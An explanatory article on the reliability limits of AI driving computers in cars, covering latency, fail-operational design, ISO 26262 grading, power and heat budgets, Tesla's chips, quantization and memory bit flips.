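# Safety and reliability limits on AI computers in cars: backup hardware, power, adversarial attacks and regulation

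## What a driving computer does and the ways it can fail

A driving computer turns a vehicle's sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration commands. Both cars that assist a human driver and driverless taxis have one. Its tasks range from automatic emergency braking, which the European Union has required in newly registered cars since July 2024, to all of the driving. Neural networks do much of this work. Engineers train them in data centres and then install them in the car. Running a trained network on new input is called inference. The hardware usually consists of one or more systems-on-chip (SoCs), each of which combines processors, neural-network accelerators and memory controllers on one chip.

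A driving computer can fail in two ways: it stops working, or it keeps running and issues a wrong command. The car is usually moving when this happens, and there may be less than a second to correct the problem. Much of the engineering, and many of the rules, therefore concern who or what takes over when the computer fails.

### From camera frame to brake command

*An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura et al., 2026) describes a computer that Sony Honda Mobility developed for production cars. The computer has two general-purpose SoCs and two chips used only for inference.

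When the front camera's shutter opens, the computer tags the frame with its exposure time. The tag stays with the data through every later step so that the results of different programs can be matched to the same instant. One network stage extracts features from each camera's image. The next merges those features with data from radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a single overhead view of the surroundings. Software then tracks objects and lane lines, adds traffic signs that the second SoC has recognised, and passes the result to a planning network. The planning network outputs a path of 50 points, a tenth of a second apart, covering the next five seconds. A motion controller converts the path into commands. If the car has to slow down, it sends a request to the brake controller, which raises the hydraulic pressure at the wheels.

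Some designs shorten this chain. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines the end-to-end approach, in which a single network turns raw sensor data directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. The Sony Honda computer runs a partial version of this approach alongside the longer chain. The car normally follows the end-to-end path, while the step-by-step path checks the end-to-end output against the route and the traffic rules.

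Saito and colleagues measured an average of 296 milliseconds from camera shutter to finished plan, against a budget of 350 milliseconds. The measured time excludes the motion controller and the brakes. They tested stationary and predefined scenarios and give no proven upper limit on the delay in heavier traffic.

The upper limit on delay matters because delays vary. He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, timed a test vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving program. A pass from sensing to decision took 522 milliseconds on average, including 369 spent moving data between programs. One pass in a hundred took longer than a second, and the worst took 1,418 milliseconds. At 40 miles per hour (64 km/h), a car travels 1.79 metres every 100 milliseconds, so it would cover about 9 metres in an average pass and 25 in the worst one before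 the brakes began to act.

*SWIFT* (2026) tested how delay affects driving by holding back each command to a simulated car for a fixed time. With 100 milliseconds of delay, the car completed 52% of its routes successfully and earned a driving score of 75.6. The score fell to 50.2 at 500 milliseconds and 11.3 at one second, when the car completed fewer than 1% of the routes. The car also made a new decision only once per delay period, which made the test harsher than the delays alone suggest. Even so, a loop that both reacts and decides once a second is plainly unusable in traffic. The Sony Honda chain takes 296 milliseconds per pass but starts a new pass every 100 milliseconds, so its delay can't be matched directly to one of the *SWIFT* results.

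### Why the computer is in the car

Running a driving model in a data centre is attractive because the chips there are faster and less constrained by power and heat than those in a car. Many cars could also share them, whereas the hardware in a private car sits idle while the car is parked, which is roughly 95% of the day. Parsa, Han and Choi (2026), in *Can the Cloud Drive?*, put the cost of onboard hardware for the largest driving models at up to $8,500 per vehicle per year.

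The first obstacle is uploading the sensor data. Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, drove around Minneapolis and measured average uplinks of 47 to 78 megabits per second on three operators' networks. Four cameras and a lidar need about 309 megabits per second. Handovers between cells increased the delay of a frame by up to 85%. A car can send much less data if it does the first stage of image processing itself and uploads only the extracted features, but it then has to carry part of the driving computer.

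Delay is the second obstacle to offloading driving functions to the cloud. After trials on public 5G in Germany, Dettinger, Weiß and Weyrich concluded in *Directives for Function Offloading in 5G Networks* (2025) that offloading seems suitable only for functions that can tolerate a round trip of more than 150 milliseconds. They had no connection losses on their route, which counts in favour of offloading. *Real-World Deployment of Cloud-based Autonomous Mobility Systems for Outdoor and Indoor Environments* (2025) is more optimistic. It reports that a 5G-linked system met a 100-millisecond limit for about 99% of messages, and treats this as a sign of readiness for large-scale use. It is hard to agree where braking is concerned, because at ten messages a second, 1% means a late message every ten seconds on average.

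Better networks and servers will make delay a weaker argument for computing inside the car. Parsa and colleagues modelled 1,296 combinations of network generation, model type, upload method and fleet use in New York City. In 2026, 487 of them met both the upload limit and a 100-millisecond deadline. None of those used the largest class of model, which the researchers expect to start meeting both requirements around 2028. They still recommend that regulators require a fallback inside the vehicle, because networks have outages and server sites fail. A car that loses coverage at speed needs an onboard system that can drive it, at least for a while.

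According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's remote staff answer questions from its robotaxis, with a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds from centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds from those abroad. The system in the car can reject their advice.

### Who takes over

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the usual scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* defines the levels by the roles that the human, the automation and the rest of the vehicle play in driving and in the fallback when something goes wrong. Three levels matter most when the computer fails.

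A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and brakes while a human supervises at all times. If its computer fails, the driver takes over at once.

From Level 3 upwards, the system is called an automated driving system (ADS) because it does the whole driving task while it is active. It does so only within its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. At Level 3 the driver may stop watching the road but has to take over after a warning. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* says this "fallback-ready user" must respond in good time both to a request to intervene and to a vehicle failure that affects the driving. Safe Autonomy (2021), a blog on the safety of automated vehicles, explains that, contrary to a common misunderstanding, the driver has no duty to notice objects that a working Level 3 system has missed. The driver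 is therefore a backup if the computer breaks down, but offers little protection if it makes a mistake while still working.

At Level 4 no human has to take over, because the system must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. Level 5 works the same way without the limits of an operational design domain (ODD). The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 is less sharp in practice than these definitions suggest, since the 2021 revision of SAE's document also allows some automated fallback at Level 3, as ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported.

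A minimal risk condition is the stable stopped state that a car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. The UN rules of 2026 call this a mitigated risk condition. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) called the older term ambiguous. That term covers both a car stopped on the hard shoulder and a car stopped in a live motorway lane, although the second is far more likely to be hit from behind.

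These roles determine what the hardware must do after a fault. A fail-safe system shuts down harmlessly, which can be enough at Level 2, where a supervising driver is ready to take over. A fail-operational system keeps working long enough to bring the car to safety. Level 4 needs this because nobody may be ready to drive if the computer shuts off at 120 km/h. Level 3 needs it at least until the driver responds.

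### Four causes of a wrong command

A car that brakes hard on a clear road may have a random hardware fault, which is a physical failure of a component, such as a flipped bit in memory or a broken solder joint. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018), written for the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, traces how brakes can malfunction, including one path from a defective circuit in the brake controller to too much pressure at the rear wheels. Nobody can predict which unit will fail, but the rate of such faults can be measured across many units.

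A systematic fault is an error in design or software that appears in every copy under the same conditions. In October 2021 Tesla released software that could break communication between two chips when the car woke from standby. The networks that process video then ran irregularly, and the system calculated wrong speeds for other vehicles. Some cars braked unnecessarily. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) covers 11,704 vehicles and states that all of them had the defect. Tesla knew of no crashes and began distributing corrected software two days after the faulty release.

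A functional insufficiency produces a wrong result even though nothing is broken. A network might classify the shadow of a bridge as a stationary obstacle, causing the car to brake, or it might miss a pedestrian. In both cases, the chips calculate correctly and the program runs as written, but the trained network is not good enough for that scene.

The last cause is deliberate interference. In an attack called spoofing, someone beside the road could, for example, transmit a false radar echo that the sensor registers as a real vehicle ahead.

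Adding a second, identical chip helps only against random hardware faults. Tesla's 2019 driving computer had two SoCs that each worked out a plan, and AnandTech's *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs* recorded that the car acted when the two plans agreed. A separate safety processor compared them, according to WikiChip. If a bit flips in one chip, the plans differ and the comparison exposes the fault. But if both chips run the same program on the same frames, they share any programming error. Both networks also classify the bridge's shadow as an obstacle, and both receive the false echo, so the plans match and the car brakes. A second chip can even add a weak point, as in the 2021 recall, where the trouble began in the connection between two chips.

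A second chip's protection against hardware faults depends on the two chips failing independently. In a common-cause failure, one event disables several parts at once. For example, two chips that share a power supply both stop working if it fails. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* distinguishes this from a cascading failure, in which the failure of one part makes another part fail.

### Failure rates and safety grades

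Engineers express the rate of random hardware faults in FIT (failures in time), the number of failures per billion hours of operation. A chip with a rate of 10 FIT fails on average once per 100 million hours, which for a single car is more than 11,000 years of continuous running. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day accumulate 100 million hours in 100 days, so their manufacturer should expect about one failure every 100 days. No comparable figure exists for programming errors or misread shadows, whose frequency depends on how often the car meets the conditions that trigger them.

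How much effort a possible malfunction deserves is a separate matter. ISO 26262, the main international standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, answers it with the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a grade from A to D that it gives to a safety requirement. D is the strictest, and the higher grades bring numerical targets for hardware failures. Three ratings determine the grade:

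- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how likely the car is to be in the situation where the malfunction would be dangerous.
- Controllability runs from C0, generally controllable, to C3, difficult or impossible to control. It covers the reactions of everyone involved, including people outside the car.

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a convenient way to combine the three numbers, which is to add them. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the total is lower, or any of the numbers is zero, no ASIL is assigned and ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

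Unintended full braking on a motorway can be rated partly with simple rules from *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for language models that carry out this kind of analysis. The rules rate exposure to highway driving as E4 and the severity of a speed difference of 30 km/h or more as S3. A car braking at full force loses 30 km/h in about a second, so a car following closely can soon be approaching at that speed difference. The exposure rule is crude, and every language model in the benchmark did better on exposure. For motorways, however, it fits with Becker and colleagues, who read E4 as a situation that may well take up more than a tenth of driving time. The driver behind has very little time to react, which points to a controllability rating of C3. The ratings add up to 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which gives ASIL D. Becker and colleagues also arrived at D for unintended deceleration, taking the worst case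 across the driving situations they considered.

The grade depends on judgement. If the braking were weak enough for following drivers to cope, a C2 rating would lower the grade to ASIL C and a C1 rating would lower it to ASIL B. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) allows a requirement to avoid unnecessary braking to fall anywhere from QM to ASIL D, depending on the scenario. Experts also differ on the same scenario. For unintended acceleration at 100 to 130 km/h in heavy traffic, one analyst in the NHTSA study chose C2 and another chose C3. There is less room for judgement from Level 3 automation upwards, where controllability generally rises to C3 because the person in the car may be unable to intervene.

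A grade also applies only to the system analyzed. Becker and colleagues examined faults in the brakes and in the transmission of braking requests, but not failures in other systems that cause a wrong request. A brake controller built to ASIL D can therefore carry out a mistaken command from the driving computer just as it would a correct one.

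## Time, power and heat: what limits the size of the network

A larger neural network usually recognises more and plans better, but on the same chip it takes longer to produce each output and uses more energy doing so. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car travels 3 metres during a delay of 100 milliseconds. The largest network a car can use therefore depends on how quickly the car must respond, how much electricity it can spare and how much heat it can remove.

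### The 100-millisecond target

Many engineers aim for 100 milliseconds from sensor data to decision. In 2018 Lin, Zhang and colleagues, in *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving*, derived this target from human reaction times. Drivers take about 600 milliseconds to react when they expect an interruption and 850 when they don't, while the fastest human actions take 100 to 150. They argued that an automated car should beat even the fastest human actions, so it should finish processing within 100 milliseconds.

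They also wanted a new result at least every 100 milliseconds. The Sony Honda computer keeps that pace by processing several frames at once, but each frame can take up to 350 milliseconds.

The 100-millisecond limit is therefore a convention that production cars can depart from. The tolerable delay also depends on speed. In 300 milliseconds a car travels 9 metres at 108 km/h but only 2.5 metres at 30 km/h, so a slow shuttle can use a slower network than a car on a motorway.

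Lin and colleagues built a test system from a network that detects objects, another that tracks them, and a program that locates the car by matching camera images to a stored map. On a 16-core server without accelerators, one pass took 7.9 seconds on average, and one pass in 10,000 took longer than 9.1 seconds. Their fastest design ran detection on a graphics processor (GPU) and the other two tasks on custom chips. With that design, one pass in 10,000 took longer than 16.1 milliseconds, although the figures for the custom chips came from published designs and simulation. None of their designs met the target with cameras sharper than Full HD. Better chips have since made that workload easy, and developers have used the extra capacity to run much larger networks.

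### Average delay and worst-case delay

At ten frames a second, a delay that affects one frame in 10,000 occurs about every 17 minutes. In the 2018 tests, locating the car on an ordinary processor took 41 milliseconds on average, but one frame in 10,000 took more than 294. A design that kept this step on the ordinary processor and used GPUs for everything else met the 100-millisecond target on average but missed it on those rare slow frames.

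Safety engineers would prefer a time limit that no frame can exceed, called the worst-case execution time. In *FALCON*, Que, Liu and Yao (2026) show how hard this is to establish for a GPU. They ran a small image network 100,000 times on the same input. On a Jetson Orin NX, an embedded computer from NVIDIA, the slowest run took up to 4.4 times as long as the median. On a data-centre GPU in a shared cluster, the ratio reached 23.6. Because the input never changed, the variation came from the hardware and its system software. The longest run time recorded on the Orin also kept growing as the test went on, so a long test drive without a late frame doesn't prove that all later frames will be on time.

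GPUs and deep-learning software behave this way because their makers mostly optimise for work done per second. A data-centre operator can accept a few slow answers if the machine stays busy. The GPU's scheduler decides at run time which task goes next, and tasks compete for memory. The CPU causes further delays because it launches the GPU's work in hundreds of small pieces, and the GPU waits whenever the CPU is late. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) reports occasional long delays from this cause even when the controlling program had a CPU core to itself. Moving the whole loop onto the GPU removed them.

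The network's design also affects how much its running time varies. Some networks skip empty parts of a scene to save work, so their running time depends on what the camera sees. For one such network, Que and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 27.5% of the mean. Another network that skips empty space but always makes the same number of queries varied by only 1.1%. A designer who needs to meet a firm deadline can therefore still save work this way, provided the remaining work is fixed.

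Better scheduling also helps. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UrgenGo*, gave urgent GPU tasks priority on a self-driving bus and cut the share of missed deadlines by 61% compared with the best earlier scheduler. This is a large improvement in practice, but it doesn't guarantee that every deadline will be met. Methods that predict the worst case can offer guarantees, but according to *DARIS* (2025), they often reduce the amount of work a GPU can do or give overly pessimistic limits. The car then has to reserve time that most frames don't need, which leaves room only for a smaller network.

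### What happens when a result is late

If the network doesn't finish processing a frame in time, the simplest response is to drop it and start on the next one. At ten frames a second and 30 m/s, the car travels another 3 metres without new information for each dropped frame. It can keep following its last plan in the meantime. The Sony Honda computer's plan, for example, covers five seconds, so the motion controller still has a path to follow, but that path doesn't account for a child who has just stepped into the road.

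A watchdog is a timer that triggers a set response when a result does not arrive in time. In the *FALCON* design, the watchdog sends the previous map of occupied space, shifted to account for the car's movement and marked as stale. Que and colleagues tested this on a programmable chip that draws at most 6.6 watts when running networks. Over 300,000 frames, some output always arrived no more than 10.2 milliseconds after the 100-millisecond limit. The watchdog acted 421 times, or about once every 70 seconds at ten frames a second.

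However, the test used a stand-in workload instead of the complete network, which took about 1.3 seconds per frame on the same board. The experiment therefore supports the timing mechanism but does not show that the board can process frames in time. The stale map would also omit any pedestrian who first appears in the missed frame.

Setting the timer is a compromise between false alarms and slow reactions. *Hardware-Aware Characterization of Edge AI Inference under LLM-Driven Fault Injection* (Pasandideh, Azarafza and Rettberg, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on two small computers in which tight time limits gave up to 30% false alarms, mainly because of competition for memory. In a car, a false alarm could lead to needless braking or an unnecessary request for the driver to take over. A looser limit avoids this, but the car travels farther before the system reacts. One late frame rarely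 justifies stopping, so it makes sense to tolerate an isolated miss and react more strongly to several in a row.

### Driving models that reason in language

Vision-language-action models have made deadlines harder to meet. Such a model takes in camera images, writes a short text about the scene and the intended manoeuvre, and then produces a path. It writes the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token normally requires another pass through the language network.

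NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports 99 milliseconds per plan on a workstation GPU. Writing 40 tokens of reasoning takes 70 of those milliseconds, and a version without reasoning needs only 29. A car moving at 30 m/s travels 2.1 metres while the model writes its reasoning. With reasoning, the error in the predicted path fell by 12% in difficult scenes, and the share of 75 simulated scenarios in which the car left the drivable area fell from 17% to 11%. NVIDIA also drove a test vehicle with the model in city traffic.

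The later public model is much slower. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashDrive*, measured 717 milliseconds for Alpamayo 1.5, which has 10 billion parameters, on the same type of GPU. The inputs differ, since NVIDIA's original tests focused on two front cameras and the public model takes four frames from each of four cameras. Li and colleagues reduced the time to 151 milliseconds by removing repeated work:

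- Three of the four frames from each camera were already in the previous pass, so the computer processes only the new one and reuses the stored results.
- A small model drafts several tokens at once, and the large model checks them together.
- The model refines its path in eight steps, of which the middle ones change little, so the computer skips four of them.
- Lower numerical precision and fewer separate GPU launches save further time.

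The error of the best of six predicted paths grew by about 8 centimetres on average, a small loss of accuracy. The time of 151 milliseconds was measured on a workstation GPU, so it is a poor guide to how long the same task would take on a computer that fits in a car.

Delays are far longer on weaker hardware. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed the first public version of Alpamayo on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*. Generating one path took about 4 seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 120 metres. Generating six alternative paths took 13.3 seconds, which the researchers cut to 4.1 seconds, mainly by using the same reasoning for all six.

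Their measurements also show why the average is a poor guide for these models. In their tests, Alpamayo usually wrote 11 to 20 tokens and never more, but its default limit is 256. At the measured 10.12 tokens a second, 20 tokens take 2 seconds and 256 would take 25. Only a lower limit in the software would rule out longer text, and the researchers caution that a tight limit might make the reasoning worse.

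On a Jetson AGX Orin mounted in a vehicle, the *Trailblazer-F* (2026) method for speeding up path generation cut one driving model's time from 1,710 to 870 milliseconds and another's from 5,105 to 3,733. Times from different test set-ups are hard to compare. For example, *Commit2Drive* (2026) lists about 1,106 milliseconds for the ORION model on a data-centre GPU and 251 on a gaming card.

A major reason for the gap between desktop and embedded computers is memory speed. To write a token, a chip has to read most of the language model's parameters from memory. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) estimates the shortest possible running time by taking, for each part of a model, the longer of its calculation time and its data-transfer time, and adding these up:

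T = Σ max(operations ÷ calculation speed, bytes ÷ memory speed)

A 575-watt desktop GPU and NVIDIA's 130-watt Jetson AGX Thor have similar calculation speeds in this comparison, at 210 and 250 trillion operations a second, but the desktop GPU can move 1,792 gigabytes a second and the Thor only 273. A model that docks a lunar rover would take at least 108 milliseconds to run on the desktop GPU and 340 on the Thor. Its measured median on the desktop GPU was 225 milliseconds, about twice the minimum, so it would probably take well over 340 on the Thor. A driving model of the same type would meet the same limit.

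For now, large language-based models are too slow to control a car's brakes alone. Jeon and colleagues point out that developers often pair one with a lighter network, which makes long delays acceptable. The lighter network can keep driving when the language model has not yet produced an output.

### The cost in driving range

In an electric car, the computer and the motor share a battery. Suppose the battery holds energy E, the car travels at speed v, and everything except the computer draws power Pt. Without the computer, the battery lasts for a time E/Pt and the range is vE/Pt. A computer that draws power Pc reduces the range to vE/(Pt + Pc). The share of range lost is therefore:

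1 − Pt/(Pt + Pc) = Pc/(Pt + Pc)

A car that uses 150 watt-hours per kilometre draws 150 × 50 = 7,500 watts at 50 km/h. A 100-watt computer then costs 100/7,600, or 1.3% of the range. If consumption per kilometre stays the same at other speeds, the losses are:

| Computer power | 20 km/h | 50 km/h | 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 W | 3.2% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 500 W | 14% | 6.3% | 3.2% |
| 1,000 W | 25% | 12% | 6.3% |

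The loss is greatest in slow traffic because the computer keeps drawing power however little distance the car covers. On a motorway, air resistance raises consumption per kilometre, so the real loss is smaller than the table shows. A robotaxi in a congested city is close to the worst case because it moves slowly and its computer has to keep running at traffic lights.

A computer's power use also reduces fuel economy in petrol cars. Lin and colleagues give a rule of thumb that each additional 400 watts lowers it by one mile per gallon, or about 3% for a car that gets 31. A petrol car's alternator supplies only 1 to 2 kilowatts for all its electrical equipment, so a 1-kilowatt computer could use most of that power.

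### Heat and the second computer

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. Lin and colleagues assumed that the car's air conditioning removes this heat and uses 77 watts for every 100 watts removed. On that assumption, a 1,000-watt computer and its cooling together use 1,770 watts, and the loss of range at 50 km/h rises from 12% to 19%. For a Chevrolet Bolt, Lin and colleagues calculated that one processor and three GPUs reduced the range by 6%, or by 11.5% with map storage and cooling included.

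This assumption is pessimistic for much of the year. In cold weather the waste heat can help warm the cabin, and a liquid loop with a radiator needs little power as long as the coolant is warmer than the outside air. Lin and colleagues chose the cabin for the computer because temperatures elsewhere in a car can reach 105 °C, while the ordinary processor in their example had to stay below 75 °C. Chips made for cars tolerate more heat. Tesla's 2019 chip meets grade 2 of the AEC-Q100 automotive standard, according to WikiChip, and that grade covers ambient temperatures of up to 105 °C.

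A chip that gets too hot lowers its clock speed to avoid damage, which engineers call throttling. This saves power but lengthens every calculation. A network that needs 80 milliseconds at full speed takes about 120 at two-thirds of the clock speed, so it misses a 100-millisecond deadline. Poor cooling can therefore make the computer miss its deadline, and a timing test on a cool bench can miss the problem. Engineers need to time the computer with all its programs running, at the highest temperature at which the car may drive.

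A backup computer increases power use and heat. If a car's main computer draws 500 watts, running an identical backup all the time raises the loss of range at 20 km/h from 14% to 25%. A smaller backup, or one that stays mostly idle, uses less power but can't immediately run the same large network. To fit two full computers within a fixed power limit, designers have to give each one half the power.

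### How Tesla saved power in 2019

Tesla faced this problem with HW3, the driving computer it introduced in 2019. The company wanted it to replace the previous computer in existing cars, so it had to work with their wiring and cooling. Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues, who presented the design at the Hot Chips conference that year, limited the whole computer to under 100 watts and each of its two chips to under 40. Tesla also aimed to lower part costs so that it could afford the second chip.

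The computer met the target. It draws 72 watts with the full software running, according to WikiChip, compared with 57 for its predecessor. Tesla reported that it processes 21 times as many frames per second on the same software, which implies about one-seventeenth of the energy per frame. Three design choices account for much of the saving.

The first is simpler arithmetic. The chip's neural-network accelerators multiply 8-bit whole numbers and add up the results in 32 bits. Adding two 32-bit floating-point numbers, the format common in training, takes about nine times as much energy as adding two 32-bit whole numbers.

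Tesla also reduced data movement, because reading a number from memory can take more energy than calculating with it. Each accelerator has 32 megabytes of memory on the chip, which keeps most intermediate results out of the slower main memory. The accelerator multiplies each of 96 input values by each of 96 weights, so it performs 9,216 multiplications with only 192 numbers.

Finally, the accelerators work efficiently on one input at a time (a batch size of one). A data-centre server often processes several requests together so that it reads each weight once for the group. *DARIS* notes that real-time systems usually can't do this, because they have to handle each input as soon as it arrives. A car that collected eight successive frames at ten frames a second would delay the first by 700 milliseconds.

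The neural-network accelerators use only 15 of the computer's 72 watts. The general-purpose processors, memory, image processing and other parts use the rest. Even accelerators that used no power would have cut the total by only about a fifth.

### What lower precision does to accuracy

Quantization converts a network's numbers to ones with fewer bits. The developer chooses a step size s and replaces each value x with the nearest whole number of steps, round(x/s). Eight bits allow only 256 levels, so a smaller step preserves finer differences but covers a narrower range of values.

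Que and colleagues ran into this conflict when they converted a network that maps the occupied space around a car. In one layer, 99.9% of the values were below 6, but the largest was 206.6. A step size large enough to cover the whole range left only about five levels for the values below 6. They therefore cut off everything above 32, which by the same arithmetic gives those values about 25 levels.

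The 8-bit version on the chip scored 29.88 for mean overlap between predicted and real occupied space, or 92.8% of a 32-bit version's score. Rounding may not explain the whole loss, because the version on the chip also scored 1.55 points below an 8-bit reference version. An average can also hide where the errors fall, since a network might keep its score on roads and buildings but stop detecting some distant cyclists. For a safety case, developers need results for each type of road user and for difficult conditions.

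Designers can keep higher precision where errors do the most harm. Li and colleagues stored the weights of Alpamayo 1.5's language part in 4 bits and calculated with 8-bit values, but kept the part that produces the path at 16 bits. Memory use fell from 31.6 to 18.3 gigabytes. Other improvements had already removed most of the delay, and this change cut the running time by 14%, from 176 to 151 milliseconds. For large models, the memory saved may matter more than the time, because a model that doesn't fit in memory can't run.

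### From HW3 to AI5

Tesla's 2019 computer, HW3, has little room for models of this kind. Each chip has 8 gigabytes of memory, less than half of what the reduced Alpamayo 1.5 needs. A model with 7 billion parameters at 4 bits each occupies 3.5 gigabytes, and the chip reads memory at 68 gigabytes a second, so reading the model once takes at least 51 milliseconds. The chip has to do this for each token, so twenty tokens of reasoning would take more than a second, even with nothing else running. *ParkSense* (2026), which proposes using the spare capacity of car computers to find parking spaces for delivery drivers, estimates that HW3 could fit only a language model of 2 to 3 billion parameters beside its driving software.

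The same source lists the capacity of newer computers in trillions of operations per second (TOPS). HW3 has 144 TOPS and NVIDIA's Orin has 254, both for 8-bit whole numbers, while NVIDIA's Thor has 2,000 for 8-bit floating-point numbers. For HW4, which Tesla now calls AI4, *ParkSense* gives only an estimate of 300 to 500.

The 72-watt figure for HW3 covers a complete computer running its driving software. The 130-watt figure for the Jetson AGX Thor covers an embedded module and is a thermal design power, the amount of heat the cooling system should be able to handle. A car that runs two modules, or adds cameras and cooling pumps, needs more power, so none of these figures is the total electricity a car uses.

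Efficiency has improved more slowly than capacity. *Data Centers on Wheels* (Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman, 2022) compared ten existing or announced car chips from NVIDIA, Tesla, Mobileye, Qualcomm and Xilinx. Operations per watt doubled about every 2.8 years, although the chips varied widely around that trend. At this rate, a tenfold improvement takes about nine years.

In its third-quarter 2026 earnings call, Tesla put the computing power of its next chip, AI5, at about ten times that of AI4 (Faisal, 2026, *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car*). The chief executive, Elon Musk, has spoken of 12 times. Neither figure specifies how much electricity the chip draws. If AI5's efficiency only kept up with the trend, it would draw considerably more power than AI4 at full load. A chip designed for a few specific networks could do better than the trend, as HW3 did.

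Tesla may not put AI5 in its cars soon. On November 22, 2026, Musk wrote that AI5 would go to Optimus, the company's humanoid robot, and that cars would stay on AI4, which he called "enough to solve superhuman driving". In January he had said that AI5 would make the cars almost perfect. According to Faisal, Tesla also considers AI4 sufficient for its robotaxis. Musk has also mentioned AI4.5, a modest revision with mostly faster memory, but has not made clear whether cars will get it.

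The decision keeps the power demand of new Teslas roughly where it is and means better driving has to come from software that fits the existing chip. It is not yet clear whether AI4 is enough. Tesla says its newest driving software, which began reaching customers on November 21, is 25 times safer than the previous version, but it has published no data to support this.

### The electricity use of a whole fleet

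A hundred watts is a small load for one car, but Sudhakar and colleagues estimated the annual emissions if nearly every car had a powerful computer. They multiplied the number of cars by the average computer power, the hours driven per day, 365 days and the emissions per kilowatt-hour of electricity. If one billion cars each drove for an hour a day with an 840-watt computer, the computers would cause about 140 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent emissions a year, as much as all the world's data centres in 2018.

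The researchers also simulated a world in which 95% of 1.2 billion vehicles are automated, with uncertain driving times and electricity sources. In 90% of the simulated cases, emissions reached the data-centre level at a computer power below 1,200 watts, so a 1,200-watt limit would usually be too high to keep emissions below that level. With the study's central values of 0.79 hours of driving a day and 471 grams of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour, emissions reached that level at roughly 900 watts.

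Emissions up to 2050 depend on how fast the networks grow. If their workload doubles every three years and automated cars take 95% of the market by 2050, efficiency would have to double every 1.1 years to keep emissions at the 2018 data-centre level. The observed doubling time was 2.8 years.

The study leaves out the sensors, the manufacture of the computers and the training of the networks, all of which would raise the total. But its workload is a guess about future cars. The researchers assumed networks that process images from 8 to 16 cameras 30 or 60 times a second, with 10 to 100 separate tasks per image. They measured the power on a desktop GPU and converted it to the efficiency of NVIDIA's Orin.

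Cars with computers like Tesla's are far below these levels. A billion of them at 72 watts, each driving for an hour a day, would use about 26 terawatt-hours a year and cause less than a tenth of the emissions in the 840-watt case. Driverless taxis use more power for longer, but there are few of them. A fleet of 10,000 robotaxis with 1-kilowatt computers running 15 hours a day would use 0.055 terawatt-hours a year, about 0.03% of the 205 terawatt-hours that data centres used in 2018. For the fleets of 2026, each car's range is a much stronger reason to save power than the world's electricity supply. That could change if hundreds of millions of privately owned cars ran language-based driving models on 1-kilowatt computers.

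## Random hardware faults inside the chip

Large on-chip memories make neural-network accelerators efficient, but every bit they hold can flip between 0 and 1. Most flips have no effect on the car, though a few could make it fail to detect a truck. The circuit that caused the error may work normally again a moment later, so a workshop inspection might find nothing wrong. The chip therefore has to catch the error as it happens.

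### How a bit flips

Infineon's *Accelerated Neutron SER Testing and Calculation of Terrestrial Failure Rates* explains what happens when a particle strikes a memory cell. An alpha particle, often from traces of radioactive material in the chip's packaging, frees electric charge along its path. A neutron, produced when cosmic rays hit the atmosphere, frees charge indirectly by colliding with an atom in the chip. The struck transistor collects the charge, which shifts its voltage. The cell's other transistors pull the voltage back, but if the pulse is large enough, the stored bit flips first. The cell is undamaged, and the next write replaces the wrong bit. Engineers call this a soft error or a transient fault.

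Lowering the supply voltage saves power but makes bit flips more likely, because each memory cell then holds less charge. Narasimham, Montoya and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends and Bias Dependence of SRAM SER from 16-nm to 3-nm*, found that the flip rate rose exponentially as voltage fell in the newest memory they tested.

Bits can also flip without a particle strike. Transistors become slower with age, and heat or a dip in voltage slows them further. If a signal arrives too late in the clock cycle, the circuit stores the wrong value. A circuit with almost no time to spare may work on a cool morning and fail in hot afternoon traffic. With more wear, the fault can become permanent and leave a bit stuck at 0 or 1. Attackers can cause similar errors, for example by disturbing the supply voltage.

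### What a flip does to a number

The damage depends on which bit flips and how the chip stores numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and its value is normally:

±1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 127)

In a floating-point format with an 8-bit exponent, the exponent field for 0.5 holds 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the field's top bit gives 11111110, or 254, and the value becomes 2^127. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so flipping one bit can change it by at most 128.

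| Stored value | Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (32-bit floating point) | lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| 0.5 (32-bit floating point) | sign bit | −0.5 |
| 0.5 (32-bit floating point) | top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| 3 (8-bit integer) | 1s bit | 2 |
| 3 (8-bit integer) | 64s bit | 67 |

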